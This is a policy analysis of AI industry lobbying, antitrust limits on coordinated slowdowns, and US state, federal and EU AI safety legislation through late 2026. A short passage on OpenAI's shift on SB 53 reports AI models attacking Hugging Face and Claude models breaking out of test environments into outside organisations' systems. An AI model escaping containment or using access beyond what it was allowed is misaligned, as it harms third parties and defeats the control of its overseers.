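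If OpenAI tells Google about a new way to get around a model's safeguards, both companies can fix the weakness and still compete as hard as before. If they agree that neither will release a new model before March, their customers lose something that competition might have given them. Shared capability thresholds fall between these two cases because they are safety standards that also affect when a product can be sold.

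The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers some further protection from antitrust liability. Courts must apply the rule of reason to the joint research it covers, and a venture that notifies the government is liable only for actual losses instead of three times as much. Because Congress wrote the act for companies that do research together, it suits a joint alignment project better than a promise by each company to train its own models more slowly.

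In December 2024, the Biden administration withdrew the government's general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The two agencies asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one when aicentral wrote about the lack of guidance.

### The dispute over an exemption

Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, speaking personally, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulation and an antitrust exemption. The Indian Express reports that he believed they were asking for barriers to protect them from new competitors. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to letting a few commercially aligned companies write the rules behind an antitrust waiver.

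Gomez had a commercial reason to object, since Cohere competes with the companies that would benefit, but his concern is legitimate. Companies with the best models could set a speed limit that preserves their lead, or a safety test that suits their own methods. Outside evaluators would reduce this danger only if smaller companies and the public had some influence over the standards.

Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that OpenAI's Chris Lehane saw no need for an antitrust waiver and compared the companies' talks, then several weeks old, to safety cooperation in the airline industry. The comparison supports sharing information about accidents, but airlines that agreed to fly fewer routes would have a much weaker antitrust defence.

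Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, also suggested that existing law leaves enough room for cooperation on safety. On September 17, he said that the administration was considering whether to update the 2014 guidance for AI. He also said that any frontier developer with a concern would get a meeting, but that none had asked for one. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies did approach Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

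Most of the antitrust experts questioned for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption for agreements to slow AI but saw value in guidance. Companies can, for instance, ask the Justice Department whether it intends to challenge a planned arrangement. A favourable answer would make a lawsuit by the department unlikely, but it would not stop private plaintiffs or states from suing.

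### The Buist lawsuit

On September 18, within a week of Amodei's essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in federal court in Northern California. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

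The complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic* relies on the companies' public statements, as Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. It cites the exchange on September 12 and a July statement by senior staff at several AI companies, who said that competition was too intense for any one company to slow down alone. The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down on its own for safety reasons, and that companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026).

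The public record contains little that looks like a binding agreement. The executives agreed with a general idea, but none promised the others a particular speed. The pauses that followed differed in timing and length, and Anthropic said it decided on its six-week training delay independently of any safety incident. The plaintiffs would probably need evidence of private commitments. The companies had not responded to the claims by September 19, and the case appeared to be at an early stage in early December, with no reported ruling.

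Even a weak lawsuit can discourage cooperation. After OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic was in a position to hold back its next major model in return, but that for legal reasons it should do so without announcing a commitment. An unannounced pause gives a rival much less reason to slow down too.

### Proposals for shared limits

A statute would avoid this problem, and by late November Amodei was proposing one. In the second part of his essay, he outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement, and provide for pacing more generally. He wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

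Within hours, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed common limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before a model passed each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. OpenAI argued that common standards would let companies keep improving their models without putting more careful companies at a disadvantage. It left open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would play, according to InfoCom.

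OpenAI suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published figures with internal code, so outsiders could not check them.

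## How companies and other stakeholders block, delay or reshape rules

A company can favour regulation in general, as Anthropic did by late November 2026, and still fight a particular rule. Investors, trade associations, rival firms and governments also stop, delay or weaken rules. Researchers have documented many of their tactics but have rarely shown that a tactic changed the outcome.

### Why a few opponents can stop a popular rule

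The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that regulation, as a rule, "is acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, although people now identify the article with the idea. Stigler's explanation was that a compact group of producers can lobby, pay for campaigns and offer jobs to former politicians, while consumers are mostly unorganised and know little about the rule (ProMarket, 2021). Frontier AI fits this pattern fairly well because it has so few developers.

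Stigler also overstated his case, according to another ProMarket article. The European Union's 2009 regulation on car emissions, for example, hardly looks like something the industry acquired.

In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis offers a different reason why rules fail. He argues that the more people and institutions must agree to a policy change, and the further apart their views, the fewer changes they will all accept. A federal bill in the United States normally needs the approval of the House, the Senate and the president, so opponents can stop it at any of the three. This helps any opponent, including an advocacy group that wants to stop a weak federal bill from displacing stronger state laws.

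Opponents can also weaken a law after it has passed by blocking updates as circumstances change. Jacob Hacker, who studied American social policy, called this policy drift. For example, if prices rise and legislators leave the minimum wage alone, it buys less each year without anyone voting to cut it. Laws on AI can drift quickly because new kinds of model may fall outside old thresholds, as reasoning models did. A company that benefits from such a gap only has to prevent an amendment to keep it open.

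Mahoney and Thelen's *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* explains that the method opponents of an existing rule choose depends on whether the rule's defenders can veto a change and how much discretion the rule gives the people who interpret and enforce it.

| | Little discretion | Much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders can veto changes | Opponents add exceptions or new provisions (layering) | Opponents let the rule lose its effect (drift) |
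| Defenders cannot veto changes | Opponents replace the rule (displacement) | Opponents keep the text but turn it to other purposes (conversion) |

Mahoney and Thelen, quoted in *Gradual institutional change* (2013), expect gradual change to start in the "soft spots" between a rule and its interpretation or enforcement. California's SB 53 has a large soft spot because each developer writes its own thresholds. A developer that dislikes the law does not need to get it repealed if a vaguer framework would still comply.

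### The channels that policy experts named

Most lobbying happens in private, so for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed experts who watch it closely. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. None worked for a company that developed general-purpose models. The interviewer showed them a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

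| Channel | Interviews | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering which problems and solutions officials consider |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying officials, including at private meetings and dinners |
| Academic capture | 10 | Shaping research through funding, jobs and computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding information or releasing only what helps |
| Status | 7 | Benefiting from officials' respect for technical experts and famous executives |
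| Media capture | 7 | Influencing coverage, for example through sponsored content |

Interviewees identified donations and gifts as important in only four interviews, and mentioned procedural obstruction, such as delaying the work of a standards body, in only one. These numbers may be low partly because of when the interviews took place. Nobody was yet enforcing a law on general-purpose AI in the United States or Europe, so companies had little to delay, and the industry's large election spending came later.

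Most of the experts feared weak rules or none, but most also thought that American policy on general-purpose AI did not yet amount to regulatory capture. The sample was small and not random, so the counts show what these experts noticed, and a channel with 15 mentions is not necessarily more effective than one with seven.

### Keeping a rule off the agenda

Companies can avoid a fight over a rule's details by persuading officials not to consider the rule at all. The experts told Wei and colleagues that companies regularly warn politicians that regulation would make the United States lose its race with China, or present safety and innovation as opposites. Some executives also dismiss outside experts as out of date and say that people who build AI know there is little to fear.

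In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) identified 27 "capture mechanisms" and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles, 75 of which were from Reuters. The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape, in 15.

These counts are weak evidence of capture in Wei and colleagues' sense, which requires industry influence to produce a policy against the public interest. Birhane and colleagues counted tactics and arguments regardless of the policy that resulted. A company that says a rule would slow innovation may be right, but its statement could still count towards the total. The labels also required a lot of judgement. The two people who read each article first labelled it separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none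 in common for 35, though they later discussed their differences and agreed on a final set.

Companies can keep a problem off the agenda through secrecy, without having to argue against a rule, because officials are unlikely to propose a rule against a danger they have not heard of. One expert in Wei and colleagues' study pointed out that OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, although other companies still published such information. University researchers could provide the missing information, but those who need a company's computing power may choose questions that suit the company.

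### Offering a pledge in place of a rule

When a problem is too visible to ignore, companies can offer to deal with it themselves. One tobacco industry tactic that Birhane and colleagues list is policy substitution, which means promoting a milder measure in place of the one the industry fears. Some experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues worried that Anthropic's safety framework and the 2023 White House pledges were setting the agenda for regulation in a similar way.

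The White House Accord of September 2026 looks like a pledge that took the place of a binding rule. The commentary site AI Central notes that several signatories had spent that month asking for binding federal oversight, then signed a 308-word text with weaker terms than they had publicly demanded. But the pledge could only replace a rule that might otherwise have passed, and President Trump already opposed most regulation of AI, so the companies may have given up very little by signing.

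A pledge can also become the basis for a law, as voluntary safety frameworks did in California. It may therefore delay legislation for some years and then supply its contents. A company's response when legislators try to make its pledge legally binding is better evidence of its intentions than the pledge itself.

### Narrowing what the rule covers

Once legislators start drafting a rule, opponents can accept its purpose and argue about its scope. Experts in Wei and colleagues' study described attempts to weaken the EU's AI Act through a broad exemption for open-source models and a higher computing threshold for advanced ones. Companies have also pressed governments to regulate particular uses of AI instead of general-purpose models, which would move duties from developers to the businesses that use their models. In a theoretical analysis by Laufer and colleagues, a weak rule of this kind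 can make the final product less safe.

Rival firms and governments also take part in these disputes. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, became a shareholder in and adviser to the French AI company Mistral. Two of the experts said he had lobbied for a provision that would exempt Mistral from some of the EU's requirements. Lobbyists in Europe also appeal to national interest, which can lead a government to side with its local company. This weakens the rule, even though the government may sincerely believe it is protecting a young industry from American competition.

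A developer can praise regulation in public while its trade association opposes the bill. A congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that these associations generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI, and two other experts said that large companies have more control over an association's decisions. Legislators may mistake the association's position for an industry consensus.

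Companies often prefer to argue about technical details, where they know more than anyone else. One former congressional staffer compared this to disputing a military strategy using the army's own statistics. If companies win mainly by giving regulators large amounts of technical information, their public comment letters to American agencies should contain a lot of it.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) compares the sources cited in 2,664 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information on AI, using a language model to extract the citations. Among comments of equal length, those from government bodies, universities, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as those from businesses. Universities cited research about eight times as often as businesses, which mostly cited websites.

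Businesses were also not unusually likely to cite their own work. Of the 779 commenters, 38 accounted for 55% of all self-citations, and those 38 included 13 civil society groups and 10 businesses. Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of capture. They add that citing so little evidence is at odds with the industry's own calls for "evidence-based policymaking".

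The finding is better evidence about public comments than about companies' overall influence, because a business can give an agency unpublished data without citing anything, or make its case at a private meeting. In 2023, industry hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite. Tran and colleagues also could not measure whether any comment changed a rule. Even a comment that an agency discusses may have no effect. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

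### Moving the decision somewhere friendlier

Opponents who expect to lose in one place can try to move the decision to another. In the United States, they often do this through preemption. The tobacco industry supported state laws that stopped cities from passing stricter smoking rules, and AI companies and investors have asked for a federal law that would displace state AI laws. The usual objection to a patchwork of state laws is reasonable, but it is less convincing if the federal law would remove the states' safeguards without comparable replacements.

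Companies can also shape rules through standards bodies. A legislature may require "adequate" testing and leave a committee to define "adequate". Unlike most civil society groups, companies can afford to send engineers to years of meetings, so industry may end up with most of the seats. Some of this imbalance is unavoidable, since the companies employ many of the people who understand the tests.

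A company can also argue that a rule does not apply to it. Clearview AI, an American company that sells facial recognition, claimed that an Illinois privacy law did not cover it because it was based in New York, but a court rejected the argument. Clearview has had more success in Europe. Several data protection authorities there fined it, but it has no assets or offices in the EU and has largely avoided paying.

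Governments that compete for investment may weaken rules before a company threatens to leave. Birhane and colleagues report that German authorities discussed withdrawing laws to remain attractive to technology companies, and that Britain delayed its AI bill. They call this government complicity, but it could also be an ordinary judgement about growth, which voters can reject. Their study cannot establish which it is.

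### Delay after a rule takes effect

In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) followed 43 disputes in which people challenged an AI system or the organisation responsible for it. They used court documents, official findings and news reports to trace each dispute over time. The organisations responded in six main ways:

- They denied responsibility, for example by blaming a customer or the AI system itself.
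- They denied the harm or played it down.
- They tried to restrict who could challenge them, and where.
- They defended the system as accurate, efficient or good for the public.
- They withheld information, often as a trade secret.
- They made small concessions or delayed larger changes.

Pi and colleagues call the last of these strategic concession and delay. An organisation can use it to keep most of a practice even after losing. Arkansas, for instance, made exceptions for individuals who sued over cuts to their home care, but resisted changes to the algorithm behind the cuts. Amazon continued the disputed practice while it appealed against a fine.

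Idaho's state government caused the longest delay. It used a formula to set care budgets under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, and claimed the formula was a trade secret. The people affected argued that the state had denied them a fair chance to challenge cuts to their budgets. In 2017 they won a court-mandated replacement for the formula, but Idaho had still not fully introduced it by 2026.

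Some organisations resisted only briefly. In 2020, the British government dropped an algorithm for grading school exams within months. The harm was immediate, everyone knew who was responsible, and the government could use teachers' assessments instead. Pi and colleagues found that clear responsibility matters most early in a dispute, while the power to enforce a decision matters most after a victory.

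Frontier safety rules have few of these advantages. The worst harms have not happened, and a limit on development would affect a company's main business. Pi and colleagues' cases include the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, which attracted enormous attention but changed little. Most of their other cases concern organisations that used an algorithm for a particular purpose, so they are an imperfect guide to frontier developers. The cases also come from public disputes, so they leave out organisations that quietly fixed a problem after a complaint.

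Regulators sometimes cause the delay themselves. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) describes how American agencies have become reluctant to update their rules because each change requires more procedure and carries more legal risk. Dickinson sees this as a reason to rely on general law, such as liability for harm, instead of special rules for AI. The agencies' reluctance also makes drift easier, because opponents of an update can count largely on the agency's own procedures to delay it.

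### The charge that incumbents want the rules

Critics of AI regulation often accuse leading companies of the opposite, supporting safety rules because smaller competitors could not afford them. Other industries show that even rules with real benefits can put small companies at a disadvantage. Large drug companies can bear the cost of proving that a medicine works more easily than small ones, and many small American banks closed after the Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 raised their costs, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022).

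AI Central applies the argument to the White House Accord. The signatories already have safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight, so a law based on the Accord would cost them little, while a smaller developer would have to build all of these from scratch. Similarly, one of Wei and colleagues' experts said that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that its competitors have to spend the same amount.

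There is less evidence that developers have lobbied for such barriers. Ball writes that technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely" to seek rules against competitors in recent decades. The use of AI policy to affect competition came up in only three of Wei and colleagues' interviews, and two of those interviewees doubted it was happening. One thought AI companies had not yet commercialised their products successfully enough to want protection, which is no longer a good reason in 2026. The other said compliance costs hardly matter to a company that spends a billion dollars on a training run. That still holds for frontier developers, but a start-up that adapts an open model spends far less and would notice the cost of an audit.

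Accusations of regulatory capture are useful to companies that want no regulation. *Reverse Regulatory Capture*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes how industry interests warn of capture to defeat a rule. Wei and colleagues also question whether some companies that make the accusation are sincere. An investor who says that a safety bill protects large developers may be right but still be mainly concerned about the cost to the start-ups it owns.

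### Telling capture from honest disagreement

Under Wei and colleagues' definition, a company has not achieved capture if its lobbying fails or if it persuades officials to adopt a good rule. Tran and colleagues cite political scientist Daniel Carpenter's related warning that a rule can match one group's wishes without that establishing capture. To show that a company captured a rule, an investigator would need successive drafts, records of who asked for each change, some evidence of what officials would have done without the pressure, and reasons to think the public was worse off.

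Comparing a company's conduct from one bill to the next makes its sincerity easier to judge. A company that sincerely objects to a particular clause should drop its opposition once legislators fix it. If it raises a new objection each time, the clause was probably not the reason. A company that opposes state laws because they differ from one another should accept a federal law of about the same strength. Private requests are more revealing than public statements. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

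A company's support for a rule is more credible if the rule would make it do something expensive that it does not already do. A company that wants protection from competitors would probably also resist exemptions for small developers. Anthropic recommended sparing smaller companies unnecessary burdens, which is some evidence that it is not seeking such protection, although an exemption would do it little competitive harm if those companies are not serious rivals.

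It also helps to know whether people with nothing to gain raise the same objection. In AI, such people can be hard to find. One researcher told Wei and colleagues about talking with a small group at an AI ethics conference who were very critical of corporate influence. When asked, a large share of them said they had been affiliated with Google DeepMind at some point.

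## Contested rules in California, New York, Washington and Brussels

California's legislature has considered AI safety bills in each of the past three years, and several companies took a position every time. Comparing their statements on each bill helps show which objections were lasting and which were convenient. In New York, the governor rewrote a bill as a condition of signing it. Congress has argued mainly about whether to override such state laws. The European Union already had a law, so companies there fought over its details and timing.

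### SB 1047 and the veto of 2024

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have made developers of the largest models write safety plans, submit them to the state attorney general and keep the ability to shut their models down. The attorney general could have held developers liable if models under their control caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

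In a July 2024 letter to Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, Anthropic proposed cutting back the bill's "pre-harm enforcement", meaning state action against a developer before any harm occurs. It wanted the bill to focus on holding companies responsible for catastrophes they caused, the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported. Anthropic also objected to a planned agency, the Frontier Model Division, whose detailed guidance it considered too inflexible for such a young technology, according to THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024).

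Wiener gave way on much of this in August. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains that he removed the Division and scaled down its duties. He also brought court orders closer to existing California law, under which a judge can stop a wrongful act only if it threatens irreparable injury. The explicit mention of shutting down or deleting a model was taken out. Another state agency kept the power to set binding requirements for auditors. Anthropic (2024) still disliked that power, but wrote that the bill could "meaningfully improve our ability to prevent serious risks".

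OpenAI (2024) opposed the amended bill. It argued that biological, chemical and nuclear risks are matters of national security, that federal agencies have the expertise, and that states competing for the same few specialists would weaken everyone's defences. It also warned that engineers and companies might leave California. It listed the voluntary pledges of 2023 among the federal efforts already under way.

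Wiener replied that OpenAI's letter did not criticise a single provision of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That was nearly right, since OpenAI named the safety plans and a proposed state board only as examples of things the federal government should handle. Wiener could not have met that objection by amending a California bill, but he could respond to Anthropic's objections with amendments.

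Some of the opposition came from Wiener's own party. Zoe Lofgren (2024), the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to him opposing the bill, an unusual step for a member of Congress to take on state legislation. Nancy Pelosi and other members of California's congressional delegation also opposed it. Two trade associations, the SIIA and CTA, asked the governor for a veto, arguing in their *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024) that the bill would undermine innovation, hurt the state's economy and weaken national security.

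Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, because it selected models by their cost and computing power. He argued that it would miss a small, specialised model that was just as dangerous, and would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions. His objection differed from OpenAI's. Newsom (2024) wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing, and that the state could not wait for a catastrophe.

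The first half of that complaint has held up fairly well, since size thresholds go out of date. The second half is less convincing for the harms SB 1047 was meant to prevent, because a model that can help someone build a biological weapon is dangerous even if most customers use it to write emails.

### The narrower SB 53

Newsom had called for an expert report on frontier AI, which appeared in June 2025. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, reflected the report's findings, according to O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025). Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after the veto. SB 53 requires disclosure and incident reports and protects whistleblowers. It omits the earlier bill's shutdown requirement, and Wiener dropped a requirement for outside audits before the final vote.

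SB 53 still selects models by the computing power used to train them, with an additional test of the developer's revenue. It therefore keeps the feature that Newsom criticised in 2024 but omits the provisions of SB 1047 that would have cost developers most. His stated reason may still have been sincere, since a badly drawn threshold does less damage in a law about publishing documents than in one about liability. But the costs of SB 1047 probably mattered more to the veto than his message suggests.

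Anthropic endorsed SB 53, saying that it would have preferred a federal law but that AI development would continue in the meantime. OpenAI again preferred national rules. In August 2025, it asked California to avoid duplicating the requirements of other democracies (OpenAI, 2025). It cited its plan to sign the European Union's code of practice and its testing agreement with the federal government, and suggested that California treat a developer that had signed up to such a framework as compliant with state law.

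There is a reasonable case for this, because describing the same test in three formats does not improve safety. But a company can sign a code without following it, and California would have had to rely on European officials to notice a breach and act on it. A voluntary testing agreement might also have replaced the state's duties altogether.

The companies gave up little in the compromise. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, called SB 53 a step forward but considered its penalties weak even compared with those in the EU's AI Act.

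### OpenAI changes sides

By July 2026, OpenAI was praising state laws as the route to a national standard, an approach it called "reverse federalism". *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) applied the term to the laws of California, New York and Illinois. That July, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken out of test environments and entered the systems of three outside organisations.

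In August, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach a third party's security. It also wanted stronger protections against a model getting around internal controls.

Press accounts describe OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53 as a complete reversal. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) calls SB 53 a law that OpenAI had opposed, and Engadget dates the opposition to 2024, when the bill was SB 1047. OpenAI now lists SB 53 among the laws it has supported. In its 2025 letter, OpenAI did not ask Newsom to reject SB 53 but did ask for a way around much of it, which fits neither version well.

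The amendment requested in August 2026 would have required less of OpenAI than it appeared to, because the company had already extended its monitoring to training and internal testing after the attack. It would mainly have obliged competitors to do the same, but it would still have closed a gap that a real accident had exposed.

### SB 813, AB 1405 and the software industry

Two other bills dealt with who may audit AI systems. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 would have created a seven-member state commission to write two sets of standards, one for complying with California law and a higher one for developers that wanted to prove they went beyond it. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 would set up a register of auditors. "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework," she said, as quoted in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

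SB 813 passed the state Senate by 31 votes to 7, but business groups found problems in it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) summarizes their objections. The California Chamber of Commerce doubted that seven people could know enough to write standards for hospitals, banks, power grids and research laboratories. It also asked whether the standards would go through the usual public comment and court review, which the bill left unclear. TechNet, a trade association, pointed to similar schemes in Ohio and Connecticut, which could leave a developer with conflicting definitions of best practice.

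McNerney first agreed to smaller changes, such as letting the legislature appoint some of the commissioners. Then, on August 24, a week before the session ended, amendments removed the commission and the state standards and made explicit that no company has to undergo an audit. The amended bill only directed an existing agency to set requirements for "independent verification organisations", which are auditors with a state credential.

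The Business Software Alliance (BSA, 2026) welcomed the amendments but remained opposed, arguing that California was creating official auditors before deciding what needed auditing. The bill set no minimum experience for auditors, so the state might lend its credibility to people who did not deserve it. The bill also made an audit relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm, and BSA feared that companies would feel compelled to buy a supposedly voluntary audit to protect themselves in court. BSA preferred risk management programmes and impact assessments, which companies could carry out themselves.

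The worry about unqualified auditors is sound, since a bad audit can be worse than none. BSA's claim that audits are premature is harder to reconcile with its conduct in Washington. In June 2026, it supported a draft federal bill that would have forced the largest developers to undergo audits every six months, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. BSA objected in August that auditing methods were too immature for a voluntary scheme, but a compulsory scheme would need methods at least as mature. The federal draft covered only a handful of companies, but it would also have stopped states from regulating how developers build models. BSA's letters on California's bills repeatedly object to state-specific rules, and its position on that seems more consistent.

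OpenAI, a BSA member, broke with the association on September 9 and endorsed both bills. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) admitted that OpenAI had not supported some of California's pending bills before and said it had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. Newsom signed both bills the same day, while BSA still opposed them, as Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported.

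OpenAI's public endorsement contradicted its own trade association, which is rare enough to be significant. But it came nine days after the legislature had finished its work, when the commission and the compulsory-sounding standards had already been removed. The endorsement may have helped reassure Newsom, but it was too late to help pass the stronger version.

Newsom then went further than the bills on September 18, ordering agencies to carry out parts of both laws about a year early and to consider placing auditors inside frontier companies, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

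### New York rewrites the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Alex Bores, a Democrat from Manhattan, was its lead sponsor in the Assembly. The bill required large developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents, and it barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

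Technology companies and investors objected to another state law on the same models. They also argued that a developer could not know in advance what a court would consider an unreasonable risk, particularly when the harm depended on what someone else did with the model. This was the most serious objection, because the standard was vague and the fines were large.

A New York governor can sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will later amend it. Governor Kathy Hochul did this in December 2025 to obtain a law much closer to SB 53. The agreed changes removed the prohibition on release, lowered the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and defined large developers by revenue instead of training spending. Bores and his allies kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with California's 15 days, and gained a dedicated office in the state's financial regulator.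 The legislature passed the changes in early 2026.

Hochul's threat not to sign the bill was enough to make legislators accept a weaker version, because they might otherwise have had no law. That same month, President Trump ordered his administration to challenge state AI laws.

### Washington's attempts to displace state laws

The case for preemption is strongest where state laws conflict. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), cites online safety laws that require a service to verify a user's age while restricting the information it can collect to do so. He adds that small companies suffer most and may withdraw from difficult states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). By CCIA's count, state legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131.

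CCIA also estimates that preemption would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that nearly all of that is tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions. The argument about conflicting laws does not depend on this estimate, but it applies less well to frontier safety, because only a few states have passed laws on the subject and these increasingly resemble one another.

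The first attempt in Congress to preempt state AI laws was a ten-year moratorium attached to the 2025 budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, played a key role in defeating it, according to AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). Supporters then tried and failed to attach preemption to the annual defence bill.

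On December 11, 2025, Trump issued an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatening to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws were "onerous". An executive order cannot repeal a state law. By May 2026 the task force existed, but the Commerce Department still had not finished reviewing which state laws were onerous, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

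Federal pressure may have influenced Colorado's AI law. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both challenged the state's AI Act of 2024 in court. In May 2026, before any judge had ruled, Colorado replaced the act with a law that relies mainly on notices to consumers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the new version removed important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It is uncertain how much the lawsuits contributed to the change, since the original law had faced opposition within Colorado from the start.

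In March 2026 the White House published principles for a federal AI law. It argued that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" but could keep enforcing general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children's safety, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). Republican leaders hoped to attach preemption of state AI laws to popular bills on children's online safety, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*.

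Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan instead proposed a trade in their draft of June 4. It would have stopped states from regulating the development of models for three years and required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and submit to audits. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes near-universal rejection by unions, consumer groups and a House Democratic commission. The federal duties were considerably stricter than SB 53, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Opponents objected mainly to the limits on states. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who also co-founded Public First, said that states had been a backstop while Congress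 stalled, as quoted in MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

The safety provisions became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. It narrowed preemption to new state duties on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. In September, Obernolte described progress as "a frustratingly slow process" (quoted in Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

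Democrats won both chambers in the November 3 elections, which changed the bargaining. On November 19, Trahan published an outline that would preempt only state laws weaker than the federal act and leave stricter ones in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not accepted the change by December 1. This version offers companies little of what they wanted from preemption, because California could still go further than Congress.

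The federal bill would also struggle to become law. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will have 56 seats, and Trump could veto it. If neither side gives way, the state laws stay in force, so companies that block every federal compromise would still face the differing state rules they object to.

### Brussels: a code of practice and a delay

The EU's AI Act states the duties of general-purpose model developers in broad terms. A code of practice, which independent experts drafted between late 2024 and July 2025, explains how developers can meet them. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must still show compliance in some other way.

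Developers argued that early drafts required more than the Act, a fair objection to an unelected drafting group. Campaigners complained that the companies had better access to the drafters. The drafters shortened the list of risks that every signatory must assess, moving large-scale discrimination, for example, to an optional list. But they kept safety frameworks and outside evaluation, with exceptions. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the final text. Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty and measures that went beyond the Act, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

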